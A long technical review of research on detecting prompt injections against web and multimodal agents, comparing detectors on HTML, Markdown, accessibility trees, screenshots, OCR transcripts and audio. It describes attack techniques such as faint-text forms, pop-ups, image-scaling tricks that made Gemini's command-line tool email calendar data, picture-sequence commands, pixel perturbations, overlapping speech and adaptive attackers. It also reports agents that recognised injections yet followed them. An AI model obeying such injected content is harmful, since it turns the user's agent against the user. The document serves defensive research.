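The deployed agent already checked pages with a language-model classifier and 25 regular expressions. Chen and colleagues kept every page the classifier flagged and a daily sample of those that matched an expression, about 1.1 million pages after removing duplicates. They then ran each of three frontier models twice on every page to check for a real injection. Only 58,036 pages (5.3%) were classified as containing one in at least four of the six runs.

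To protect privacy, Chen and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite the text around each injection but leave the injection unchanged. The control was the same rewritten page without the injection. Claude Sonnet 5 then checked that the injection appeared in all four views of the attack page and that the control looked benign in all four. If either check failed, the researchers moved the injection elsewhere on the page and tried again.

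This check is meant to rule out coverage and extraction failures, so a miss in a text view should be a recognition failure. With a screenshot, the model may also have failed to read the text in the image.

Some injections may be missing from the Markdown and screenshot versions. Chen and colleagues cut Markdown inputs at 40,000 characters, which may have removed injections from some long pages. About 5% of attack pages are labelled as having the injection in an HTML comment, hidden text, a hidden form field or a data attribute, which browsers don't normally display. The paper doesn't explain these labels, and they may describe the original page, before anyone moved the injection. If the labels are accurate, no detector could find those attacks in a screenshot.

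### Sixteen judges on three text views

Chen and colleagues tested sixteen models as judges on 9,175 pairs. Each model received one view of one page and the same detection prompt, without the user's task. The table gives F1 out of 100 for seven of the models.

| Model | F1, HTML | F1, Markdown | F1, accessibility tree | Benign pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 | 91.30 | 91.55 | 13.82–15.10% |
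| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 | 88.96 | 89.67 | 19.13–21.21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.85 | 90.07 | 90.74 | 17.50–22.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.22 | 89.54 | 87.44 | 20.98–27.64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 | 84.89 | 84.44 | 3.77–4.84% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79.06 | 70.38 | 76.25 | 11.42–17.28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.76 | 26.15 | 23.39 | 1.41–6.45% |

For the strongest judges, false alarms are a bigger problem than the choice of text view. GPT-6 Astra's F1 varies by only a quarter of a point across the text views, but even in its best view it flags 13.82% of benign pages. If the errors were independent, an agent that reads five benign pages would have about a 52% chance of at least one false flag.

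The detectors' ranking also changes only moderately between HTML and Markdown. Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.79, so about 122 of the 136 pairs of detectors are in the same order. *Passing the Test You Trained On* reported a correlation of 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo. The two studies tested different kinds of detector, but the contrast suggests converting a page between text formats matters much less than changing the attacks and their surroundings.

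Detection of individual attacks is less stable across views. Of the attacks that the open model GPT-OSS 20B detected, it flagged 18.49% in only one of the three text views. Counting an attack as caught if the model flagged it in any view raised the true-positive rate from 73.70% in the best single view to 87.68%. The same rule raised DeepSeek V3.1's rate by 9.38 percentage points. But it also combines the false alarms from every view. GPT-OSS flagged 34.95% of benign accessibility trees, so its combined false-positive rate must be at least that high. Some of the disagreement between views might also appear if a model classified the same view twice, but Chen and colleagues do not report testing this.

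On Markdown, true-positive rates fell by 4.17 points for attacks that openly tell the agent to ignore its earlier instructions, and by 13.69 to 15.91 points for attacks that try to change the agent's role or preferences or make claims about its tools. A possible reason is that HTML tags give a judge extra evidence about where a passage sits on the page, which matters less when the wording is blatant.

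### From text to screenshots

Chen and colleagues also tested four small models on screenshots. The next table compares each model's results on its best text view with its results on screenshots. The shares of attacks flagged are approximations calculated from the published accuracies and false-positive rates.

| Model | F1, best text view | F1, screenshot | Attacks flagged, text → screenshot | Benign pages flagged, text → screenshot |
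|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83.23 | 78.70 | 90% → 83% | 26% → 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.90 | 64.81 | 98% → 64% | 67% → 34% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78.43 | 37.53 | 90% → 25% | 39% → 7% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | not tested | 34.46 | 23% | 12% |

Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 fell by nine points from HTML to screenshots, but its accuracy barely changed, going from 65.45% to 65.24%. It flagged nearly every attack and two-thirds of the benign pages on HTML, and fewer of both on screenshots. Over-flagging can raise F1 when half the test set consists of attacks. A detector that flagged every page would score 66.7, more than Haiku did on screenshots.

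GPT-5.4 nano became more cautious too, but it got worse at telling attacks from controls, and its accuracy fell from 75.25% to 59.15%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost only about four points of accuracy, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the model.

The prompt may explain part of the loss. Chen and colleagues used the same prompt for every view, and it asks the model to inspect HTML and look for attacks in comments and hidden elements. Fomin's experiments with four prompts showed how much a judge's results can depend on the wording. A prompt written for screenshots might narrow the gap, but Chen and colleagues didn't test one. They also left the frontier models, including the Claude Sonnet 5 model they had used to check the screenshots, out of the screenshot test.

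### Converting screenshots back to text

A developer with a text detector could run OCR on the screenshot and pass the text to the detector. Chen and colleagues did not try this, but in *SnapGuard*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) transcribed screenshots with a recent OCR model and ran five text detectors on the output. Averaged over eight sets of attacks, the detectors caught between 0% and 29%. These averages include some attacks with no legible text for OCR to recover.

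The results on attacks with readable instructions are more useful, because Liu and colleagues had tested several of the same detectors on the original text. On EIA, an attack that adds a faint form element to a page, Meta's Prompt Guard caught every text that contained an explicit instruction, but only 55% after OCR. PromptArmor's detection rate also fell, from 92% to 39% on EIA and from 61% to 38% on instructions in forum posts and GitLab issues.

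OCR may have missed the faint lettering. But OCR also transcribed the whole page, so a detector that previously received only the injected passage now had to find that passage among menus and prices. Du and colleagues don't report how often the instruction survived transcription, so we can't tell how much each problem contributed. Their OCR model took 79 seconds per screenshot on average, too long for an agent that takes a new screenshot after every click.

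Injections can sometimes be easier to detect from a screenshot than from text. Liu and colleagues tested pop-ups with extra wording that obscured the instruction. No single detector caught more than 1% of them from the text, while GPT-4o flagged 75% from screenshots. However, the benign screenshots came from clean webpages, so GPT-4o may have reacted to the presence of a pop-up, much as Li and colleagues' probe reacted to any banner full of lettering. A set of harmless pop-ups would have tested this.

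### Two small detectors trained on the pairs

Chen and colleagues used 29,500 of the pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, which consists of two 0.8-billion-parameter detectors built from the same Qwen model. One reads HTML, Markdown or accessibility trees, and the other reads screenshots.

Each detector gives a page a score, and a higher score means that an injection is more likely. If an attack page scores $s_a$ and its control scores $s_c$, training minimises

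$$\frac{\text{BCE}(s_a, 1) + \text{BCE}(s_c, 0)}{2} + \lambda \log\left(1 + e^{\,m - (s_a - s_c)}\right)$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the usual penalty for a classifier, and it grows as the detector gives the correct label a lower probability. The first part of the formula trains the detector to classify each page by itself, as it must when in use. The second part adds a penalty unless the attack page scores at least $m$ above its control, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

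With $m = 0.5$, the value used for both detectors, the penalty before weighting by $\lambda$ is about 0.97 when an attack page and its control get equal scores. It falls to about 0.08 if the attack page scores 3 points higher. Both pages have the same topic and layout, so a detector can't reduce this penalty by relying on those features. The controls serve the same purpose as the matched negatives in Kale and Vishwanath's training data for probes.

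Injections are often short and pages are often long, so both detectors process a page in overlapping pieces. The text detector uses windows of 512 tokens. The screenshot detector uses a thumbnail of the whole page and then full-width strips. The page's score is the highest score of any piece.

| View | F1 | Benign pages flagged | Attacks flagged at a stricter threshold | Benign pages flagged at that threshold |
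|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 98.29 | 1.35% | 97% | 0.83% |
| Markdown | 93.26 | 7.40% | 84% | 0.88% |
| Accessibility tree | 92.98 | 5.77% | 83% | 1.24% |
| Screenshot | 93.32 | 6.08% | not reported | not reported |

The shares of attacks flagged were calculated from the published F1 scores and false-positive rates. Both detectors beat every prompted model tested on the same views. The screenshot detector did about as well as the text detector did on Markdown and accessibility trees, so screenshots are not necessarily harder than text for a detector trained on them.

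But Chen and colleagues didn't test transfer from text to images. They trained the text detector on all three text views and the screenshot detector on screenshots, then tested each on the kinds of view it was trained on. The text detector can't accept screenshots because they removed its image encoder. They also didn't test whether a detector trained only on HTML works on Markdown.

The scores may overstate performance on attacks from new sources. The training and test pairs came from the same collection, and Chen and colleagues didn't hold out a source, an attack type or a later period for testing, although the injections are dated and could have been split by time. In Liu and colleagues' tests, one text classifier trained on attacks in forum posts and GitLab issues caught 90% of new examples of that type of attack but none of any other type.

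The pairs may also contain a shortcut. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the text around the injections, so on pages from live websites the injection is often the only long passage that it didn't rewrite. The controls contain no such passage. A detector could learn to find text whose style differs from the rest of the page. One could test for this by inserting harmless passages from real websites into some controls and checking whether the detector flags them.

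### Models that flag an injection and follow it anyway

Fifteen of the models also acted as agents. Each received a user's task and the attacked page, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the model had followed the injection. Models did so in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of these (74.15%), the same model had flagged the Markdown version of the page when asked to detect injections.

That share is close to the models' average true-positive rate on Markdown, which works out at a little under 80%. Taking all the models together, an attack that a model followed was therefore almost as likely to have been flagged as any other. Being able to recognise an injection when asked seems to have offered little protection during the task.

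Some of the Claude models were the most likely to flag an injection and still follow it. Claude Sonnet 5 did this on 19.74% of pages and Claude Opus 5.5 on 15.83%, compared with 1.59% for GPT-6 Astra. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, missed the injection and followed it on 18.95% of pages.

GPT-5.4 was instructed to count any movement towards the injected instruction, such as adopting a requested tone or attempting a tool call, so these figures don't mean that the attackers usually got what they wanted. In a separate test that required the attacker's whole goal, the original injections succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 on only 2.05% of tasks.

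Another difference is that the detector prompt told the model only to look for attacks, while the agent prompt told it to finish the task without pausing for confirmation. An operator can use this difference by running the same model as a separate judge before the agent acts, an approach that Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour with poisoned tool descriptions also suggested. The operator would then have to accept false alarms, which Claude Sonnet 5 raised on at least a fifth of benign pages.

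### Attacks revised after each failure

The injections on live websites were fixed texts that had not been tailored to a particular agent. Chen and colleagues therefore built a system that revises an injection after each failed attempt, using a record of what the agent did. They tested it in a sandbox with made-up private data. Each of seven agents faced 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts per task.

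| Agent | Original injection succeeded | Attacks on the agent's answer | Attacks that change files, messages or settings | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 40.57% | 7.90% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 81.43% | 28.52% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 86.00% | 59.45% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 96.86% | 83.51% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 98.00% | 82.13% | 93.55% |
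| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 96.86% | 90.03% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 97.00% | 91.41% | 95.41% |

The last three columns give success within 64 attempts. Low success with fixed injections was a poor predictor of resistance. Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both started at 0.59%, but Kimi K2 ended nearly 17 points higher. A real attacker would rarely receive such detailed feedback from a victim's agent, but could practise on their own.

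The results agree with *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which bypassed twelve defences with adaptive attacks. These attacks mostly succeeded over 90% of the time, although most of the defences had near-zero attack success in their original evaluations.

Chen and colleagues then placed their text detector in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector checked each page as Markdown before the agent read it, and the software replaced flagged pages with a notice.

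| Measure | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original injections that succeeded | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Attack success within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Attack success within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the original attack pages but only slowed the adaptive attacker down. Of the 862 attacks that succeeded against the protected agent, 848 got past the detector. The other 14 succeeded even though the detector blocked the page, in some cases because the attacker only wanted to disrupt the task.

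Users might not notice many of these attacks, because the protected agent also completed the user's task in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something in its sandbox. The pages were all in Markdown, so there is no comparable result for an adaptive attacker against the screenshot detector.

### Injections missing from the collection

Chen and colleagues' screenshot results cover only injections that also appeared as text. Regular expressions can only match text, and every injection in the benchmark had to appear in the HTML, Markdown and accessibility tree as well as in the screenshot. An instruction that existed only in the pixels of a picture would have been excluded even if the agent's classifier had flagged the page. Such attacks were already possible during the collection period. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* showed that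 instructions in faint lettering could reach Perplexity's Comet browser through a user's screenshot.

The requirement also excludes attacks that appear in one view but not in another. The vote by three models adds another bias, because it removes injections that most of them failed to recognise. GPT-5.5 was both one of the three and one of the judges tested, so its measured true-positive rate is probably too high.

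If an injection appears in every view, the operator of a screenshot agent may not need an image detector. If the operator can also obtain the page's HTML, a text detector can check that instead, and BrowseSafe-Guard did better on HTML than on screenshots. This fails when the instruction exists only in an image, and the benchmark can't measure how often that happens on live websites.

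## Web attacks that contain no readable instruction

When an instruction exists only in an image, or developers can't obtain the page's HTML, they usually convert the input to text with OCR, captioning or speech recognition and run a text filter on the result. This can fail because an image can influence a model without containing any text that OCR could transcribe.

### What string the filter receives

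| What the image contains | What the model acts on | String from OCR | String from a captioning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible text | The words | The words, if OCR reads them correctly | A description that may omit the words |
| Text that appears only after resizing | The words in the smaller copy | Nothing useful from the original, probably the words from the smaller copy | A description of whichever copy it receives |
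| Pictures that stand for words | The meaning of the sequence | Nothing | A list of objects |
| Pixel changes with no text | Altered embeddings | The page's ordinary text | Usually an ordinary description |

Legible text is the easiest case, and some detectors in *BrowseSafe++* flagged most such injections directly from the screenshot.

Many systems shrink large images before passing them to a model. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated images that look harmless at full size but show a written instruction once shrunk. In one test, a user gave such an image to Google's Gemini command-line tool, which was set to approve every call to the connected server automatically, and the model emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker. The attack also worked on Google Assistant, Genspark and several other ways of accessing Gemini. Users were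 unlikely to notice it because the command-line tool showed no preview and Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image instead of the one the model received.

Trail of Bits didn't test filters, but OCR on the uploaded file would transcribe an image that the model never receives. The developer could fix this extraction failure by running OCR on the final copy, after all resizing. Trail of Bits similarly recommends showing users a preview of exactly what the model receives, though it would prefer that systems limit the size of uploads and not shrink images at all. The abstract of a talk on the same work, Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), lists audio transformations among the other processing steps that attackers could exploit.

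NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, replaced the words of an instruction with pictures. In a harmless example from NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI*, pictures of a printer, a waving person and a globe led a model to write a program that prints "hello world". Other sequences produced commands to read or delete a file. OCR finds no text in such images. A captioning model would probably list the objects, but a list of objects contains nothing for an injection filter to flag, so the filter would receive text and still miss the attack. NVIDIA recommends checking what the model produces before it runs code or opens files. It gives no success rates, so it is unclear how often these images would override a user's own request.

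Small pixel changes can also alter a model's behaviour without forming any letters, because the image encoder turns every patch into numbers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2023 that innocuous-looking images could carry instructions into multimodal models (cited in Li and Li, 2026, *MPIDetector*). *WebInject* (2025) applied the idea to webpages. A website's owner alters the page's pixels so that an agent reading a screenshot takes an action the owner chose. OCR on that screenshot returns the page's real text, which is harmless.

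Captioning an image can create malicious text that the image did not contain. In an attack called VWA-Adv, a seller uploads a subtly altered product photo that causes the agent's captioning model to write a caption that serves the attacker. A filter can check that caption before the agent reads it.

### Measurements of OCR followed by a filter

Du and colleagues tested text detectors on transcribed screenshots, and PromptArmor had the highest average detection rate, at 29%. It caught more than three-quarters of the attacks in one collection of pop-ups, emails and messages, but none from WebInject, VWA-Adv or a separate set of pop-ups.

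SnapGuard, Du and colleagues' detector, extracts text more carefully. It reads each screenshot twice, the second time with the near-white areas inverted so that faint lettering stands out. It then searches both transcripts for requests to click something, enter credentials, follow a link or override the user. This text component alone caught 49% of attacks and flagged 5% of benign images. The requests it searches for closely match those in the test attacks, so it could catch a smaller share of other attacks.

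The full SnapGuard detector's F1 and speed also depended on its text extractor. With ordinary OCR software, it had an F1 of 0.75 and took about 1.8 seconds per image. With GPT-4o, F1 was 0.76, but each image took more than 15 seconds. With the older vision-language model LLaVA-1.5, F1 was only 0.46, which Du and colleagues attribute to the model being trained to describe whole images instead of transcribing their text.

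Filtering the transcript does little good if the model still receives the image. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with document images containing a line of legible injected text. GPT-5-mini transcribed each image, leaving out any injection it found, and the agent's model then received the cleaned transcript and the original image. The table gives the share of attacks that still produced the attacker's tool call.

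| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Filtered transcript | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Filtered transcript and a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Unfiltered transcript, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

The unfiltered transcript reduced attacks more than the filtered one did on all three models. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the model how to treat the text, and little from removing the injection. A developer who wants the filter itself to stop an attack has to withhold the image whenever the filter flags its transcript. The researchers optimised these attacks only against the undefended models, so an attacker who adapted them to the defences would probably do better.

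Giving the model a transcript can also introduce a risk that the image alone didn't pose. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, gave six models the same documents and injected commands as text and as page images. Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed a command to add a line to its answer in 73.8% of the text cases but only 5.0% of the image cases. It also obeyed commands far more often in OCR transcripts of the pages than in the page images. Poor reading can't fully explain the difference, because the models could often transcribe and identify commands they didn't follow.

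Images offered much less protection against other commands. Qwen3-VL-8B followed a command to replace its whole answer in 78.0% of image cases. Trying eight wordings also let an attacker close most of the gap between text and images for two of the three models tested this way. Still, a developer who adds OCR for a filter would do better to give the transcript only to the filter.

### Speech and other sound

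The same pipeline exists for audio. *AudioGuard* (2026) transcribes speech with the recogniser Whisper and passes the transcript to a text classifier, while a second classifier detects cues that a transcript would lose, such as a child's voice or gunfire. AudioGuard looks for harmful content, not injections. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) also transcribes speech with Whisper, but classifies it from Whisper's internal representation instead of the transcript. According to the paper, separate transcription followed by text moderation adds delay and misses audio cues. No published study seems to measure how many spoken injections an injection filter would catch when run on transcripts.

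A text defence that checks a transcript of the audio may miss some attacks. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tested 11 audio agents on malicious speech that overlapped the user's own, and the attacks succeeded 69.1% of the time on average against a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. A recogniser that transcribes only the clearer speaker would leave out the attacker's words. The paper's defence separates the voices and checks whether they are consistent, but it raises more false alarms when many people are talking. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) studies changes to sound that listeners can't perceive, the audio counterpart of WebInject's pixel changes. A transcript would probably contain only the audible speech.

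Models also seem less likely to follow injected instructions in speech than in text. When *Render Before Reading* (2026) converted untrusted text to speech, attack success fell from 27.3% to 1.3% on GPT-Audio mini and from 50.5% to 15.8% on Qwen3.5 Omni plus. Transcribing speech for an agent that can process audio directly may therefore make an injection more effective. But the experiment used only fixed attack templates and did not test transcription.

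### Twelve detectors and six web attacks

WAInjectBench gives text detectors the injected text directly, which separates recognising an attack from extracting its text. Liu and colleagues collected 991 malicious text segments and 2,022 malicious images from six attacks, along with 2,707 benign segments and 948 benign images. Two annotators marked which malicious segments contained an explicit instruction, and they agreed on 601. The benchmark covers twelve detectors, with five for text, five for images and one combination of each kind.

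PromptArmor and DataSentinel were the best single text detectors. DataSentinel builds on known-answer detection, the test in which a model has to repeat a secret string. Its developers fine-tuned that model against a simulated attacker that was learning to avoid detection at the same time.

The table gives the share of attacks that each detector caught.

| Attack | Explicit instruction? | PromptArmor, text | DataSentinel, text | Prompt Guard 2, text | GPT-4o judge, screenshots |
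|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint form element (EIA) | Yes | 91.9% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 77.6% |
| Faint form element (EIA) | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Text on webpages (VPI) | Yes | 95.6% | 86.0% | 0.0% | 93.8% for all VPI |
| Emails and messages (VPI) | Yes | 54.8% | 38.7% | 0.0% | 93.8% for all VPI |
| Forum posts and GitLab issues (WASP) | Yes | 60.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.9% |
| Captions of altered photos (VWA-Adv) | Yes | 40.4% | 9.6% | 12.8% | 0.0% for all VWA-Adv |
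| Captions of altered photos (VWA-Adv) | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 0.0% for all VWA-Adv |
| Pop-ups | Yes, amid other text | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 75.5% |
| Pixel changes (WebInject) | No text | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | 0.0% |

DataSentinel wrongly flagged 1.1% of benign inputs, and the other three each flagged less than 0.5%. The original known-answer method, which used a small model without special training, caught none of the attacks.

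PromptArmor and the screenshot judge both use GPT-4o with nearly the same prompt, so the large gap between them on pop-ups comes mainly from the input. When a detector receives a pop-up's text without the rest of the page, the text reads much like an ordinary button label, whereas the screenshot shows a box that doesn't belong there.

The judge may still have reacted to the box alone, because the test included no harmless pop-ups. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a benchmark that adds this control, using 2,092 screenshots of real websites. Each injected overlay has a twin with the same position and style but different text instead of the malicious command, so a detector that relies on appearance can't tell them apart. Along with the screenshot, the detector receives the user's instruction, so it can check whether the overlay conflicts with that instruction.

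### False statements in place of instructions

The other 390 malicious segments contain no explicit instruction. Some are captions that misstate a product's price, and others are labels that present an attacker's form field as the right place to enter an address. PromptArmor and DataSentinel caught none of the 390, and Prompt Guard 2 caught about 17, all of them captions.

The detectors received the complete text and failed to recognise the attacks, but a better text classifier might not help much. Legitimate forms can contain exactly the same label, so a filter that flagged it would flag them too. The label is malicious because of who receives the address, and the caption is malicious because the price is wrong, but neither fact appears in the text. Known-answer detection may also fail because a false price contains no competing instruction, so it is unlikely to stop the model from repeating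 the secret string.

A check could catch some of these attacks by using other information, such as whether the caption matches the listed price or where the form sends its data. Under a strict definition, a false price isn't a prompt injection, because it contains no instruction to the agent, only false information that could also mislead a person. But the distinction matters little to a user whose agent sends their home address to a stranger.

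### New attacks and reworded text

Training Liu and colleagues' simple text classifier on one type of web attack helped it detect only that type. Before training on WASP attacks, it caught none of them. Afterwards it caught 90% of new WASP attacks but still none of any other type. The training set had 42 malicious examples, and a larger and more varied set might produce a more general detector.

The image version of the classifier transferred somewhat better. When trained on EIA screenshots, it also caught some WASP and VPI attacks. But the versions that transferred raised more false alarms, and one version flagged 20% of benign screenshots.

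In a small adaptive test, Liu and colleagues rewrote the WASP attacks by hand to remove explicit instructions while keeping the attacker's aim. PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70.2% to 35.7%. In the main results, however, PromptArmor caught only 60.7% of the WASP attacks, or 51 of 84 instead of 59. The paper doesn't explain this difference, but GPT-4o may have answered differently on a second run. Measured from the lower baseline, the drop is still large, at 25 points instead of 35. Liu and colleagues don't report whether agents still followed the rewritten text, so the rewriting may have weakened the attacks as well as hidden them.

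The models behind these detectors are old for late 2026. PromptArmor and the best image judge use GPT-4o, from 2024, and several others use small open models from 2023. Newer judges would probably catch more of the reworded instructions, but they would still lack the information needed to recognise a false price.

### WebInject and a reported detection rate of 99.8%

None of the image detectors in WAInjectBench could distinguish WebInject screenshots from clean ones. The GPT-4o judge flagged no WebInject screenshots. JailGuard, which alters an image slightly in several ways and checks whether a model's answers change, flagged 5.4% of them and 5.0% of clean screenshots. Together, all five detectors flagged 12.8% of the WebInject screenshots but 16.8% of the clean ones.

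Li and Li got a very different result when they prompted three multimodal models to judge the same kind of image, with four worked examples in the prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 499 of 500 WebInject images and none of 500 benign images.

| Judge | WebInject images caught, special prompt | WebInject images caught, standard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.8% | 66.2% |
| Doubao-seed-1.6-flash | 83.4% | 11.8% |
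| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.0% | 10.2% |

The special prompt instructs the judge to look for the grain, static and greenish or purple tints that WebInject produces, and adds that real websites tend to use flat, clean colours. The high rates therefore apply to an attack whose appearance the defender already knows. Li and Li did not test an attack that tries to make the changes look different.

The benign images are a more serious problem. Li and Li used 1,000 photographs from Yoga-82, a collection of yoga poses, and 72 images from a public prompt-injection dataset. They drew the 500 benign images for the WebInject test from this pool, so at least 428 were yoga photographs. A judge could score perfectly on the photographs by labelling every webpage malicious and every yoga photograph harmless.

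The paper's list of data includes no clean webpage screenshots. It mentions "benign web screenshots" once, in a comparison with a version of SnapGuard that flagged every image. But the accuracy given there, 65.10%, is what that detector would score on the main set of 2,000 attacks and 1,072 benign images (2,000 out of 3,072). The 72 images from the public dataset may include some webpages, but too few to support a claim of no false alarms on websites. Running the special prompt on the 722 clean screenshots in WAInjectBench would be an easy way to test that claim.

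A much simpler method in the same paper produced a result that points to the same problem. OCR followed by a list of forbidden phrases supposedly caught 88.3% of the main set of attack images with no false alarms. Li and Li took those images from WAInjectBench, where more than half of the attack images come from WebInject or VWA-Adv and have no written instruction to transcribe. The phrases may have matched ordinary words on webpages. Yoga photographs contain few words, so they would rarely set off such a filter.

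Other numbers in the paper are also inconsistent. Li and Li describe using 2,000 attack images and a separate 500 WebInject images, all taken from WAInjectBench, but the published benchmark has only 2,022 malicious images. They may have used a different version. In their text test, the counts of correct and incorrect answers for all three models are all multiples of 30, which would be very unlikely if the models had judged each text independently. They also misread the benchmark's label "EI" as "embedded image", when it stands for "explicit instruction". This doesn't change the detection rates, but it means they overlooked the distinction that best predicts whether a text detector succeeds.

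It's therefore still unknown whether a prompted judge can find WebInject's changes without flagging ordinary webpages. How much this matters to an operator depends partly on the model behind the agent, because WebInject needs that model's parameters, which an outsider normally can't get for a closed model. *Repeat-After-Me* tested two older methods that compute pixel changes on one model and reuse them on another, and neither succeeded against any commercial or open model in the comparison. Written injections did succeed in the same study, so an attacker facing a closed model currently has more reason to use words. Agents built on open models are more exposed, because anyone can download the parameters and compute the changes directly.

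WebInject also makes its changes through code in the page, so the raw HTML contains a trace that the screenshot doesn't. A filter that reads HTML might find that code, but WAInjectBench includes no WebInject samples in its text tests.

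## Safety classifiers that carry over from text to images, audio and video

A developer could use a classifier that accepts images and recordings directly, instead of converting them to text for a filter. If the classifier could learn most of what it needs from text, the developer could reuse existing text datasets and would need few labelled screenshots or recordings. The best evidence that this might work comes from safety classifiers, which are built to detect harmful content, such as hate speech or requests for help with a cyberattack, rather than injections.

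### Why a text-trained classifier might work on images

To answer questions about photographs, a multimodal model has to connect a picture of a gun with the word "gun", so the two may produce similar activations in its later layers. *SafeNexus* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that language models represent inputs with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever form the inputs take.

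As a simplification, suppose that the activations $h$ for a piece of content are the sum of a part $m$ that depends on its meaning and a part $d$ that depends on the kind of input. A linear classifier trained on text computes $w \cdot h + b$. Moving the same content from text into an image then changes its score, before squashing, by

$$w \cdot (d_{\text{image}} - d_{\text{text}})$$

If this change is close to zero, the classifier works on images without adjustment. If it is large but the same for every image, the classifier still ranks harmful images above harmless ones, and the developer only has to set a new threshold. But if the image encoder loses part of the meaning, $m$ changes too, and a new threshold won't help. Real activations don't separate this neatly. Still, a drop in accuracy on images doesn't by itself show that the classifier learned nothing useful from text.

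### Holding one kind of input out of training

Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, built a safety classifier by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that accepts text, images, video and audio. They used more than 210,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe, each with an explanation of the label generated by another model. To test transfer, they trained on three of the four kinds of input and tested on the fourth, repeating this for each kind.

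| Kind of input | F1, base model | F1, held out of training | F1, included in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66.6 | 84.7 | 88.1 |
| Images | 56.3 | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| Video | 66.5 | 76.6 | 78.9 |
| Audio | 54.8 | 65.1 | 64.6 |

Training without images seems to have improved image classification nearly as much as training with them. This comparison is only approximate, because the base-model scores come from the main experiments, which may not use exactly the same data.

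Zhu and colleagues report an average F1 of 79.4 on held-out inputs and 81.8 on included ones, but these averages omit audio. With audio, they fall to 75.8 and 77.5. The F1 and accuracy values for text may also be swapped in the transfer results, which list an F1 of 88.1 and an accuracy of 80.1%, while the full classifier had an F1 of 77.2 and an accuracy of 88.0% on text. If they are swapped, the F1 for text is 77.4 when held out and 80.1 when included, and the loss is still about three points.

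These results don't show that training on text alone is enough, because every version was trained on three kinds of input. The version trained without images still had a lot of visual training data, because video frames are images.

Audio is the exception, as F1 on audio was slightly higher when audio was held out of training. One of the two audio benchmarks, WildGuardMix-TTS, is a text benchmark read aloud by speech-synthesis software. The version trained without text did worse on it, which lowered the average for the versions trained on audio. Text examples therefore seem to help a classifier recognise harmful speech. However, synthetic speech is an easy case because it contains the same words as the text and little else. The full classifier's F1 was 87.8 on WildGuardMix-TTS but only 43.7 on MuTox, the other audio benchmark.

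A classifier that accepts images won't necessarily recognise harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta designed for conversations about images. When given images alone, it labelled every one safe, so its F1 score was zero. Its average accuracy was still 64.2% because most of the images were harmless.

### Internal safety signals that text and images share

Other researchers look for a shared safety signal in the model that answers the request, and strengthen it so that the model refuses more harmful requests. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied requests whose wording is harmless but whose image makes them dangerous. In a pilot test, the model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the danger was in the text but only 53.3% when it was in the image.

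In 37% of 200 inspected failures on Qwen3-VL-8B, the model overlooked the danger in the image. In the other 63%, it responded to the dangerous item but didn't treat it as a safety concern, for example by giving advice on swapping a firearm's components. Most of the failures therefore resemble a failure to recognise danger more than a failure to extract information from the image.

To correct this, Xiao and colleagues averaged the model's activations over harmful text requests that it refused, then subtracted the average over risky image requests that it answered:

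$$v = \mu_{\text{harmful text}} - \mu_{\text{risky images}}$$

Adding $v$ to the activations at one layer made the model more likely to refuse risky image requests. At many layers it also increased refusals of harmless questions about images, so the researchers chose the layer where the two effects differed most. They then adjusted $v$ to reduce its effect on harmless questions while preserving its effect on risky requests.

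The 300 risky and 217 harmless training examples came from two benchmarks that Xiao and colleagues also used for testing, so the table shows results on two other benchmarks. In SIUO, the text and the image are each harmless, but their combination is unsafe. In FigStep, the image contains a harmful request in written words.

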